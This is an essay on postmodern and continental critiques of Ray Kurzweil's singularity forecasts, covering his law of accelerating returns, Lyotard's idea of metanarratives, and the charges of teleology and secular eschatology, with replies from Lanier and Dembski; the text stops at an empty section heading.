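# Postmodern and continental critiques of Ray Kurzweil's story of technological progress, and the replies to them

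## Kurzweil's account of progress and the terms his critics use

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who argues that technology improves at an ever faster rate, that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and that people will merge with them by 2045. He studied computer science and literature at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the development of the first software that could read printed text in any font, and later worked on language technology at Google. He has published his forecasts in a series of books since 1990. Their central idea is the singularity, which Kurzweil (2005) defines in *The Singularity Is Near* as a future period when technology changes so fast and affects people so deeply that human life can never go back to what it was.

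Philosophers in the continental and postmodern traditions have mostly criticized the kind of story Kurzweil tells rather than the engineering. His story runs from the Big Bang to a universe full of intelligence. These critics find in it an assumption that history has a purpose, a religious hope expressed in technical terms, and a claim to authority for the people who build the machines. Assessing their criticism takes care because Kurzweil makes several claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

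### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his central claim the law of accelerating returns, and he states it most compactly in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004). He argues that in an evolutionary process, the results of one stage become the tools of the next, so each stage starts with better tools and takes less time. DNA gave living things a protected record of a design, from which further variations could start. Once animals had settled body plans, in the Cambrian explosion, organs such as the brain could develop quickly. Kurzweil considers technology the same kind of process. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, and later engineers used existing computers to design new ones.

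In Kurzweil's account, such a process increases order, which he defines as information that fits a purpose. A random string of digits doesn't qualify because it is noise, and a strictly alternating string doesn't because it gives no new information after the first few digits. The better the information fits its purpose, the greater the order. The purpose is survival for living things and profit for a program that evolves investment rules. More data does not necessarily increase order. Nor does more complexity, since one simple theory may replace several complicated ones.

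"Purpose" here is closer to what a biologist means by function than to a goal for the universe. But the definition leaves a gap in the law because survival and profit have no common unit. Nobody can measure order itself to show that it has risen exponentially from the first cells to the microchip. Kurzweil instead relies on stand-ins, chiefly the time between major innovations and the computing power that a given sum of money buys.

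Kurzweil estimates that the overall pace of innovation doubles every ten years, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. (The figure comes from counting ten years at twice the pace of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times.) Computing improves faster. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He attributes the shrinking interval to a second feedback loop, in which firms spend more on improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises.

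Exponential growth usually stops. In an illustration Kurzweil likes to use, lily pads double every few days until they cover a lake and have no room left to spread. He accepts that any single technology also reaches a limit. Each follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then a leveling off as the method nears its limit. He argues that growth continues because new methods replace old ones. As a method matures, researchers and investors turn to alternatives, one of which has generally found a niche already. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer hold a vacuum. By about 1960 transistors had a firm market in portable radios, and they went on to replace the tubes. Kurzweil counts five such methods in computing: the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular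 doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, and he favored three-dimensional molecular circuits as the next method.

This chain of S-curves lets Kurzweil account for any technology that has stalled, but it also requires a successor to appear every time. To show that one will, he offers four handovers within one industry, which is his best documented case, an argument about incentives, and the assertion that the resources behind the growth are "relatively unbounded." This is a fair reason to expect a fifth handover, but it is much weaker than the support physicists have when they call something a law.

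### Six epochs

Kurzweil places the law within a history of the universe, told as a history of information in six epochs. The first is physics and chemistry. Atoms formed a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang, molecules followed, and their structure holds information. The second epoch began several billion years ago, when life arose and DNA came to store its designs. The third began with animals that had nervous systems, because a brain can detect patterns and record them. Humans, who combined abstract thought with an opposable thumb, began the fourth epoch, technology, and some of their machines can now sense, store and evaluate information too. Kurzweil uses the word "indirection" for the way each epoch depends on the one before it, as tools depend on brains and brains depend on DNA.

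The remaining two epochs lie ahead. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with technology, and the singularity begins. Kurzweil titles the sixth "The Universe Wakes Up." Intelligence, by then mostly nonbiological, spreads out from Earth and rearranges matter and energy so that they compute as efficiently as physics permits. He calls this outcome "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe." How long it takes depends on whether anything can travel faster than light, which Kurzweil calls highly speculative but does not rule out.

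Kurzweil treats all six epochs, four past and two forecast, as one continuous process. On a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity" he plots major events by how long ago each happened and how much time passed before the next. The gap was about two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall near a straight line, and they do so again when he combines fifteen lists of milestones from different sources. A separate literature examines numerically whether the line reflects history or people's habits in choosing milestones. Even if the line is convincing, it is evidence only about the past, not about whether intelligence will leave Earth or fill the universe.

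Kurzweil writes that the singularity will also increase people's power to act on their destructive inclinations, so its "full story has not yet been written." He expresses no similar doubt about whether the sixth epoch will come. He also insists that the machines of the fifth epoch will belong to human civilization, as its nonbiological part.

### The dates, and whether they have moved

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would have enough raw power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. Good enough software models of the mind would follow by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He put the singularity at 2045.

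Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates. In her critical review of the book, *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek (2025) lists them as 2029 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses people in every intellectual domain, and 2045 for the singularity. She adds that Kurzweil calls AGI inevitable.

He has not changed the dates since. Discussing the book on the radio program Science Friday, he conceded that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, and said he was "sticking with" 2045. He gave 2045 again in an October 2025 award lecture at MIT, according to *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), a report from the university's school of humanities and social sciences. Most recently, a short item on the Hungarian news site ma.hu, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi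 intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (September 24, 2026), reported that he was holding to his old forecast.

Kurzweil has changed what he predicts for these dates, though. In 2005 his milestone for 2029 was the Turing test. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of a podcast from January 2026, reports that he now sets that test aside because passing it only requires matching an ordinary person. He now defines human-level AI as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights across them, which is a harder standard. For 2045, he spoke at MIT of intelligence expanding a millionfold, while the podcast summary gives a thousandfold. A less central date, for "longevity escape velocity," seems to have slipped. This is the point at which medical progress gives back a full year of life for every year that passes. In a heading in the 2024 book, he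 promises it to diligent people by around 2030, but in the lecture he said roughly 2032.

### Good's explosion, Vinge's horizon, Kurzweil's merger

Two other ideas share the name "singularity," and an objection to one of them often has no force against another.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the first in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion." His argument starts from a single machine and doesn't depend on a law of history, a predicted date or a cosmic ending, so someone who thinks technical progress has been slow and patchy can still accept it. Its weak point is the assumption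 that each improvement leaves the next one within reach, and Kurzweil's charts of past innovation do little to settle whether that is true.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, instead described the singularity mainly as a limit on prediction in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. He wrote that once minds greater than human ones drive events, the world will differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from other animals, and the old rules will no longer hold. This limit is usually compared to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing. On this account, the world after the singularity may not be an improvement, and people today may not recognize it as part of their own history.

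*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini, identifies the explosion, the merger and the horizon as the most consequential of at least nine overlapping theories. It also shows that the labels fit the people only roughly. Vinge's 1993 paper names three mechanisms: the steady acceleration of technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition. Competition was the new one. Vinge argued that so much would depend on having superintelligent machines first that people would stop at nothing to get them.

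Kurzweil's version of the singularity is a merger of humans and machines. It includes Good's loop as one part of the process, in which enhanced scientists and machines redesign themselves faster and faster. Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil thinks that seeing past the horizon is difficult "although not impossible," and he describes life beyond it at length, from virtual bodies to robots in the bloodstream. In his mathematics, growth stays finite and continuous, and the apparent rupture exists only for people who remain unenhanced. The objection that nobody can narrate life after the singularity therefore counts against Kurzweil, but Vinge could agree with it. Objections to a cosmic destiny don't affect Good's argument.

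### A forerunner in 1904

Kurzweil traces the idea of the singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked in the 1950s that progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race." Fisher and Severini point out that the American historian Henry Adams had worked out something close to Kurzweil's law half a century before von Neumann's remark.

In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) used coal to measure progress. He estimated that world output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and that a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for each earlier decade, which gave 234 horsepower for 1835, a figure he considered accurate enough. He then traced an acceleration back to 1400, and more loosely into prehistory, without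 vouching for the numbers. He wrote that such a law "cannot be supposed to relax its energy to suit the convenience of man," and predicted that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. He thought the human mind had so far kept up with each new force, but that to continue doing so "it would need to jump." Fisher and Severini report that by 1909 Adams was predicting that the curve would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

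Adams's method is much the same as Kurzweil's. Both take a striking series, work out a doubling time, and extend the series back into the deep past and forward to a crisis. Adams's tone is quite different. He believed in the acceleration but did not claim to know where it led. He begins by warning that images are not arguments, and he considers several endings. The mind might pass through the crisis into a new equilibrium, as a comet rounds the sun, or it might break up like a meteor, or reach its limits of growth as a plant does.

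### "Postmodern," "continental" and three terms of criticism

Continental philosophy is a loose name for traditions that developed mainly in Germany and France after Kant, including phenomenology (the study of experience as people live it), existentialism, hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation) and post-structuralism. The name distinguishes them from analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking universities. No single doctrine or method separates the two, and the division owes more to who taught and read whom in the twentieth century. Martin Heidegger's critique of technology, which many of Kurzweil's critics draw on, is part of continental philosophy.

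"Postmodern" is a more troublesome word. The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, in *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), defined it, with an apology for oversimplifying, as "incredulity toward metanarratives." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* (2018), opponents later used the label to lump together thinkers who were often at odds, among them Michel Foucault, Jacques Derrida and Gilles Deleuze, and to accuse them all of denying that there are any facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Postmodernism* shows that scholars still disagree about who counts as postmodern. Lyotard's definition is the useful one in the dispute over Kurzweil. It describes a distrust of stories about where history as a whole is going, which is compatible with accepting all the published figures on transistor counts.

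A story of that size is a metanarrative when people use it to justify knowledge or institutions. Lyotard's examples include the emancipation of the working subject and the creation of wealth. Kurzweil's six epochs are an obvious candidate for the term.

Legitimation is the process by which a claim, institution or power comes to count as rightful. Lyotard starts with lawmakers, who need authority to make binding rules, and extends the idea to science, where someone must have the authority to set the conditions a statement must meet to count as scientific. In Kurzweil's case, the question is whether his story of the epochs gives AI developers a mandate that nobody voted on.

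Eschatology is religious teaching about the end of the world, judgement and salvation. Sarosiek calls Kurzweil's vision a "secular eschatology," by which she means that he presents technical progress as inevitable and describes it in the language of salvation and destiny.

The objection that Kurzweil builds a goal into history without acknowledging it is common well outside the two traditions that made it famous. Sarosiek argues partly from biosemiotics, the study of how organisms interpret signs, and Fisher and Severini work in a department of government.

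### Four claims under one word

That objection is usually called teleology, the explanation of a process by the end toward which it moves, but critics do not always use the word in the same way. Fisher and Severini apply "teleological" to the view that a radical, technology-driven transformation of humanity is inevitable. Sarosiek writes of "a secular teleology of progress" in which technology takes over the role of evolution, and in the same passage describes a conviction that acceleration has "ontological necessity." Whether something must happen is a separate question from what it is for. The word covers at least four claims, listed here from the easiest to support to the hardest.

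| Claim | What a person who makes it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A trend exists. | Computing power per dollar has risen for more than a century. |
| Convergence | Selection or competition drives different paths to the same outcome. | Rival companies and states, each afraid of coming second, all end up building superintelligent machines. |
| Necessity | It will happen whatever anyone does. | Human-level AI will arrive even if every government tries to stop it. |
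| Purpose | The end explains the process or gives it meaning. | Brains and computers came into being so that the universe could wake up. |

Each claim needs a different kind of support. Data can establish a direction, though a trend may always change. Convergence needs a mechanism, and a mechanism works only while its conditions hold. For example, a treaty that removed the advantage of being first would weaken Vinge's mechanism. Belief can also help drive a mechanism. Fisher and Severini observe that people who expect AI to transform society have a reason to race for it, and so help to bring about what they expect.

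To show that the process is necessary, one would have to rule out every way it might stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did not go that far. Fisher and Severini report that he thought the arrival of a posthuman condition depended on whether present trends continue and whether superintelligence is technically feasible, and that he judged both likely but neither certain. They call this the weak form of the belief and Kurzweil's the strong form.

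Purpose is the hardest of the four to support because no amount of trend data could establish it. But it does not imply the other three. A process can have a goal and fail to reach it, as most acorns never become oaks, so refuting necessity does not refute purpose. Nor do direction and necessity imply purpose. Adams asserted a direction and something very like necessity, but no purpose.

Kurzweil's charts support the claim that technological progress has a direction. His account of investors moving to the next technology as the old one levels off is a reasonable argument for convergence. When he calls AGI inevitable, he is claiming necessity. "Destiny" is harder to classify because it can mean either a fixed outcome or an outcome that gives the whole process its point, and we can tell which he means only from how he uses the word.

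## What Kurzweil's own texts say about purpose and God

Kurzweil uses "destiny" in more than one way. In the prologue to the 2005 book, he calls the singularity the destiny of "the human-machine civilization." In a later list of principles, he writes that human intelligence will saturate the universe, and adds, "This is the destiny of the universe." In the next sentence, he writes that people will determine their own fate instead of leaving it to the "dumb" forces that now move the stars. In chapter 6, he quotes his own 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he called the fate of the universe "a decision yet to be made."

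These statements are compatible if he means that intelligence is certain to fill the universe and will then be free to decide what to do with it. That would make the expansion inevitable but would not yet give it a purpose. Kurzweil's own reasoning does not support even the claim that intelligence is certain to fill the universe. He concedes that if nothing can travel faster than light, the expansion will take billions of years instead of hundreds and will stay within "our light cone," the region that signals from here can reach, which may be much smaller than the entire universe.

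Critics can find a purpose in Kurzweil without relying on the word "destiny," because he states one outright. In chapter 7 he writes that "the purpose of the universe reflects the same purpose as our lives," which is to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge. The New York Review of Books picked out this passage in its review. Williams's review for Philosophy Now, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, picked out a line about God, and the essay *The Singularity* sets a passage about spirit beside St. Paul and Hegel. An online appendix, *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that his vision has an "implicit" notion of history moving toward a predetermined end, but Kurzweil states it openly. His reasoning is harder to trace, and it starts with his definition of order.

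### Who defines the problem?

If order is information that fits a purpose, someone or something has to supply the purpose. Kurzweil recognizes this when he writes that order needs a measure of success "tailored to each situation," and in his 2004 statement of the law he says that the key to both biological and technological evolution is "defining the problem."

In biology the problem is survival, and nobody defined it. "The purpose is to survive" is shorthand for a process in which organisms vary and the traits of those that leave more offspring spread. Kurzweil's best example is the thumb, whose pivot point shifted during human evolution and gave our ancestors a power grip and fine control that chimpanzees lack. The animal became hardly any more complex, but by Kurzweil's measure it gained order because the new hand worked better. A biologist could explain the example fully by saying that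 ancestors with the new hand left more descendants, without mentioning purpose.

Kurzweil then takes the shorthand more literally. As evolution moved toward humanoids, he writes, "the objective itself evolved" into outthinking adversaries and manipulating the environment. But selection favored cleverness in our lineage only because it helped that lineage survive, while grass and bacteria went on surviving without it. Cleverness is one means of survival among many, and calling it the objective makes the human lineage look like the main one.

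An evolutionary algorithm is a program that breeds candidate solutions to a problem and keeps the best ones. Here a person does define the problem, so the program serves someone's purpose in the ordinary sense of the word. To design a jet engine, for example, the programmer writes a "utility function" that scores each design on performance and efficiency.

Kurzweil suggests measuring technology at large by economic success, which means that designers and buyers do the selecting. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) used this measure to answer Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, who had pointed out that dinosaurs did not keep growing forever. Kurzweil replied that a larger body may or may not help an animal, whereas more computing for the same money clearly gives a technology an advantage. This is a proper convergence argument because it identifies a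 selection pressure, the people who exert it, and a reason for it to keep pushing in the same direction. It also implies a stopping point, since the pressure eases once buyers have what they want. In the same reply, Kurzweil explains that transportation has leveled off partly because telephones and networks now meet many of the needs that people used to travel for.

The universe has no buyers, but Kurzweil looks for a substitute in a section of chapter 6 called "The Ultimate Utility Function." He starts from the physicist Lee Smolin's theory of natural selection among universes, in which black holes give rise to new universes, so universes good at making black holes leave the most offspring. Kurzweil adds that the most powerful computer physics allows would be a black hole, and concludes that optimizing a universe for black holes and optimizing it for intelligence "are one and the same."

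Kurzweil himself supplies the objection when he notes that most black holes, like most rocks, perform no useful computation, and that only a well-organized one would count as a computer. Smolin's kind of selection would favor universes that produce more black holes, whether or not those black holes are organized. Kurzweil also acknowledges that Smolin gives intelligence no role in the process. In Smolin's account, life is a by-product of conditions, such as plentiful carbon, that also help massive stars form.

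The complexity theorist James Gardner closes this gap by conjecturing that intelligent life itself produces the new universes, so that selection would favor intelligence directly. Kurzweil shares Gardner's belief that intelligence is the most important phenomenon in the universe, but he gives no evidence that intelligent life produces universes, and he writes that it is hard to imagine how anyone could test evolutionary theories of the early cosmos in general. If Gardner is right, selection among earlier universes would explain why this one suits intelligence. The universe would then have a purpose in the sense that a thumb has one, but Kurzweil wants it to have more purpose than that.

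### How order becomes the goal

In chapter 7, "Ich bin ein Singularitarian," Kurzweil lists his convictions and describes them as a personal philosophy, "not a proposal for a new doctrine." One is that the purpose of life is to create and appreciate ever-greater knowledge, and so to move toward greater "order." He refers the reader back to chapter 2 for the meaning of "order."

In chapter 2, though, order was a measure of how well information served a purpose that was already fixed. In chapter 7, order is itself the purpose. Together, the two chapters imply that the purpose of life is to fit the purpose of life better, which doesn't identify the purpose. Kurzweil says this purpose is knowledge. That is a respectable purpose, but he gets it from his values and not from the law of accelerating returns. In the next item on the list, he extends the same purpose to the universe, introducing the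 claim with "As I see it" and giving no argument.

The earlier chapters contain evidence of a direction, a decent case for convergence wherever there are buyers, and repeated claims of necessity. Kurzweil introduces purpose when he starts treating a measure as a goal.

In an exchange with Molly, an invented character from 2004, Kurzweil rules out the idea that a mind at the beginning of the universe intended this purpose. He agrees with Molly that he has turned an old idea around. Instead of a conscious creator who started the universe and then bowed out, he has a conscious universe that will "bow in" during the sixth epoch.

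A purpose might also be built into nature, as the oak is supposed to be built into the acorn. Gardner comes close to this view when he compares the laws of physics to DNA that holds a recipe for life and intelligence. Kurzweil quotes the comparison but doesn't argue for it. He explains why the constants of physics suit life so well with the weak anthropic principle, which doesn't require a purpose. According to this principle, nobody would be here to ask the question in a universe that did not allow life.

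### Spirit, and a God who comes last

When Kurzweil writes about infusing the universe "with spirit," he is predicting that matter throughout the universe will become conscious. He uses "spirit" to mean consciousness, and he qualifies the sentence with "in a sense." The sentence sounds more supernatural by itself than in context. Just before it, he explains that to transcend means to go beyond, which need not involve another world. His example is that random strokes on a canvas are only paint, but become art when arranged in the right way.

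This prediction conflicts with Kurzweil's own views about consciousness. Earlier in the same chapter, he insists that no objective test can conclusively show whether something is conscious. He expects people to accept machines as conscious because the machines will be persuasive, which he calls "fundamentally a political and psychological prediction, not a philosophical argument." Yet he tells Molly that he expects the universe to wake up as a matter of "informed understanding" more than belief, and that this expectation has the same scientific support as the existence of the universe. By his own account, science cannot provide that understanding. At most, trends in computing could support a prediction that the universe will behave as if it were awake.

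The lines about God that critics quote most readily come from a dialogue between Kurzweil and Bill Gates. Gates remarks that Kurzweil's optimism is almost a religious faith. Kurzweil answers that "we need a new religion" and proposes two principles for it, respect for consciousness and the importance of knowledge. When Gates asks whether this religion has a God, Kurzweil says, "Not yet, but there will be." He expects the universe to wake up once intelligence has saturated it, and says, "That's about as close to God as I can imagine."

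The dialogue with Gates may not be entirely serious, since the two men also joke about a charismatic operating system, and in other dialogues Kurzweil talks with Darwin, Freud and a woman living in 2104. In the acknowledgments, Kurzweil thanks Gates for permission to include the dialogue and for ideas that went into it, which suggests that it was composed rather than transcribed. But the critics' case does not depend on the dialogue, because Kurzweil makes much the same claim in ordinary prose. He writes that monotheists describe God as infinite in knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. He argues that evolution produces more of each, and so "moves inexorably toward this conception of God, although never quite reaching this ideal."

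Kurzweil uses the word "God" inconsistently. In the Gates dialogue, God will exist once the universe wakes up, while in the prose passage God is a limit that nothing ever reaches. With Molly, he lets the word mean the universe as it already is, for the sake of her question. The prose version is the most careful of the three, but it still rests on the premise that evolution tends toward more beauty and more love, and none of Kurzweil's many charts track either one.

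Kurzweil partly concedes the general charge that he is offering a religion. The writer George Gilder described his views as "a substitute vision" for people who have lost their traditional faith. Kurzweil calls this understandable, since there are at least apparent similarities to religion. But he says he started from a practical problem, how to time his inventions for the market, and that being a singularitarian is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding." He also says, in the same chapter as the Gates dialogue, that the world doesn't need another dogma or cult.

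His upbringing may partly explain why he borrows religious words so freely. His parents, who had fled the Holocaust, wanted a less provincial religious education for him, so they chose a Unitarian church. The children there studied each religion for six months, attending its services and talking with its leaders. Kurzweil writes that the religion he was really raised with was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas."

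### Lanier: too much religion

Kurzweil had tried out several of these ideas a few years earlier, in his argument with Lanier. In "One Half a Manifesto" (2000), Lanier attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism," roughly the belief that everything, including people, is best understood as information processing. In a postscript, he asked whether Kurzweil's "exponential theory of history" came from "choosing points that fit the curves he wants to find."

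Kurzweil answered that the trends only become clearer as he adds more data points. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device from around 1901 offered better value than the machines of 2001. That is a good reply about computers, but Lanier had asked about a theory of history, and history has no catalog of devices that could supply more points. Someone has to decide what counts as a milestone, and researchers have continued to dispute those choices with numerical arguments.

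Lanier also described the predicted singularity as "an eschatological cataclysm." Kurzweil rejected both the doom and the religion this implied. He wrote that the singularity would simply continue the evolutionary process and would be neither utopian nor dystopian. But in the next paragraph he called the progress of evolution "a spiritual direction" and compared its products to the attributes of God, which seems to fit Lanier's religious description.

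In 2001 Kurzweil was more cautious about calling the future inevitable than he later became. He told Lanier that the exponential pace of evolution would inevitably continue, but that no particular story of the twenty-first century was inevitable. He also said that "our destiny is in our hands," although he counted technology as part of those hands. By 2005 he was calling the singularity itself "the inexorable result" of his law of accelerating returns.

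In the exchange, Kurzweil wrote that there is a critical role for philosophy, "which we sometimes call religion." He was agreeing with Lanier that subjective experience is real, and arguing that philosophy has to take over because science can't settle questions about it by measurement. The remark has no bearing on his forecasts, though it looks like a confession when quoted alone. When he reused the sentence in the 2005 book, he left out the words about religion. Given what he says to Gates in the same chapter, it would be rash to conclude that he cut them out of embarrassment.

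### Dembski: too little

William Dembski, a mathematician, philosopher and leading figure in the intelligent design movement, attacked Kurzweil from the other side. The movement holds that living things show the work of a designer. Dembski's essay in the collection *Are We Spiritual Machines?* was titled "Kurzweil's Impoverished Spirituality." Kurzweil responded, and Dembski replied in *The Primacy of the First Person*.

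Dembski breaks Kurzweil's case into seven steps, which run from the purely material evolution of human beings to computers that surpass them once someone has programmed in the right patterns. His objections to the early steps depend heavily on intelligent design, which biologists overwhelmingly reject. He also argues that evolutionary computation succeeds only when an intelligent person fits the scoring rule to the problem, and this point holds up without intelligent design. He quotes the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who says that the rule must embody the engineer's common sense as well as her conscious goals, and Kurzweil says much the same about utility functions. Dembski takes the point as support for a designer of life, which doesn't follow, because organisms can live or die without anyone scoring them. The point does weaken Kurzweil's cosmology, because he gives the universe a utility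 function but can show neither a programmer who wrote it nor rival universes that died out.

Dembski's main argument concerns who "we" are in Kurzweil's claim that we cannot touch matter and energy directly but do experience the patterns underlying things. If minds are patterns too, Dembski argues, then there are only patterns interpreting patterns, and no person is left to interpret them. He compares the brain to a book, which informs only when somebody reads it. Kurzweil had joked that if Dembski's "extra-material stuff" existed, he would like to know where to get some. Dembski replied that Kurzweil already had it, because the "I" who wanted some was that stuff.

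This is a good reply, but it assumes that a person could not be a pattern of the right kind, and Kurzweil believes that a person is one. Dembski admits that such a reduction might be possible, and asks how we could know. Some of his supporting evidence is out of date. He had seen no program that understood language better than a three-year-old, and current language models plainly do. His question about who is there still applies because it isn't about performance, and Kurzweil agrees that no test can answer it.

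Dembski says Kurzweil had defended himself mainly by denying that a material world must be simple and predictable. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil also rejects the label "materialist" and calls himself a "patternist," arguing that the matter in a body is replaced within weeks while its pattern persists. He devotes about six pages of chapter 9, his long response to critics, to "The Criticism from Theism." *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, an online guide to the chapter, paraphrases the criticism as "AI isn't spiritual."

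That objection concerns what machines can be. Kurzweil lists fourteen criticisms, ranging from software and quantum computing to government regulation, but none of the headings covers the separate objection that he has smuggled a goal into history. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal generally unfriendly to transhumanism, complained that when Kurzweil answered critics at a conference, he picked "really low-hanging fruit" and did not engage the smartest of them. On the subject of purpose, his list of criticisms supports this complaint.

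### The forecast without the cosmos

A sympathetic reader could cross out every passage about purpose, spirit and God in Kurzweil's book without weakening the forecasts for 2029 and 2045. Kurzweil estimates that recreating the functions of the human brain takes between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. He uses the price of computing to predict when that will be affordable, and he expects studies of the brain to supply much of the software. In a set of questions and answers written to accompany the book, he makes the forecast without appealing to purpose, spirit or God, and bases it on the acceleration of information technology and the ability of machines to share knowledge instantly.

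Kurzweil rejected even forecasts that extend the chart running from the first cells to the World Wide Web. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had cited one such attempt, and Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called it "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis is logarithmic. He wrote that the only point of such graphs is to show that acceleration has occurred. A forecaster needs a linear time axis and also has to show that technologies are available to keep the trend going. In the same reply, he agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event. These claims are much more modest than the ones he made a year earlier in chapter 7.

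Kurzweil's sixth epoch can also be derived without assuming a goal, because he reaches it by arithmetic, though the extrapolation is enormous. He projects that a trillion dollars will buy about 10^69 calculations per second by 2100. Using an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd, he puts the capacity of all the matter in the universe at about 10^90, or 10^86 if only one ten-thousandth of it goes to computing. If the growth curve continues and the speed of light is no barrier, intelligence would reach that capacity before the end of the twenty-second century.

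Without the crossed-out passages, Kurzweil gives no reason to be glad about the sixth epoch. He can still point to longer lives and less poverty, and he does, but those benefits to people are no reason to want distant galaxies turned into computers. A universe computing at full capacity would fit his arithmetic even if nobody in it were conscious, yet he told Lanier that a world without subjective experience "may as well not exist." He needs the spirit passages, or something like them, to explain why the sixth epoch would be worth having, and they rest on the claim about consciousness that he says nobody can test.

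Kurzweil presents technological progress as inevitable. He writes that two world wars and the cold war "failed to make the slightest dent" in the pace of technology, and he calls the singularity the "inevitable next step" in evolution. For critics who object mainly to that kind of certainty, the objection would still apply if he dropped his claims about God and the purpose of the universe.

All of this evidence concerns what Kurzweil has committed himself to and doesn't bear on whether machines will do what he predicts. Kepler was right that the planets' orbits are elliptical, even though he was looking for a divine geometry in them. Kurzweil's texts also can't show why readers accept the story. The New Atlantis's reporter watched the 2009 audience enjoy a talk that came almost straight out of the book, and decided that people had come "for the man, not for the ideas." That was a guess based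 on watching the audience, and confirming it would have required asking them.

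## Lyotard on grand stories and the justification of knowledge

Lyotard wrote *The Postmodern Condition* in the late 1970s for the university council of Quebec, which wanted a report on knowledge in the most developed societies. He expected computers to change both research and teaching, and he asked what would then justify paying for either. He offered the computerized society only as a working hypothesis, which he did not claim was original "or even true," and he warned against putting much faith in futurology.

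### Why science needs a story

Lyotard starts from the different things people do with sentences. Ludwig Wittgenstein called these language games because each has its own rules, as chess does. "The university is sick" is a description, so a listener can ask whether it is true. "Give money to the university" is a request, so a listener can ask whether it is just, but not whether it is true. In technology, a good move is an efficient one. The rules of a game hold because the players accept them, not because the rules justify themselves.

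On this account, science is the game of description played under strict rules. Scientists must be able to support their claims with proof. No experiment can settle what counts as proof without already assuming an answer, so experts settle it by agreeing among themselves. Their agreement lets them work, but it gives nobody outside the laboratory a reason to value the work. Lyotard argues that scientists and governments have supplied that reason by telling stories, which are not knowledge by scientific standards. Plato did this when he explained what knowledge is with a story about prisoners in a cave. Scientists still do it when they present a discovery as an epic on television, and states pay for such epics because the credibility of the state depends on them.

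Many readers took this as an attack on the reliability of science. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2021), in *The Bactra Review*, reads it more narrowly, and I see nothing in Lyotard's main argument that requires the broader reading. The stories explain only why science is worth pursuing, so a reader can give them up and still trust its results.

### Humanity and spirit

Lyotard examines two such stories. In one, the hero is humanity and the goal is liberty. According to this story, everyone has a right to science, but priests and tyrants have kept people from it, and education will give it back. Science then serves a free people, who learn from it what is possible and decide what to do. Lyotard finds this story behind the primary schools of the French Third Republic.

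The other story is German, and its hero is spirit, which gradually comes to know itself. Lyotard connects it with the founding of the University of Berlin between 1807 and 1810. Wilhelm von Humboldt wanted the university to pursue science for its own sake and to form the nation's moral character. The philosophers around him reconciled these aims by treating every science as a stage in a single development. In Hegel's *Encyclopedia*, a finding in chemistry matters more for its place in that development than for being true. Lyotard thinks Marxists wavered between the two stories. They could treat the sciences as tools for freeing the workers or as part of the march toward socialism.

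Lyotard argues that both stories undermine themselves. On the German account, a statement counts as knowledge only if it has a place in a universal process of development. But that rule is itself a statement, so it counts as knowledge only if such a process exists, which the philosopher simply assumes. A skeptic can then treat it as the rule of one more game that nobody has to play. The story of emancipation fails because prescriptions don't follow from descriptions. Nobody can derive "Open the door" from "The door is closed." Similarly, nobody can derive which laws would be just from a true description of a society.

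Shalizi points out that this is the familiar distinction between "is" and "ought," which Max Weber, Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper would all have accepted. That makes Lyotard less original than his reputation suggests, but also harder to dismiss, since much of his case rests on a point that defenders of science usually grant. Lyotard's historical claims are weaker. He writes, without giving evidence, that most people have stopped missing the lost stories. His two main cases come from France and Germany, and Shalizi complains that he ignores Britain.

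### Efficiency takes over

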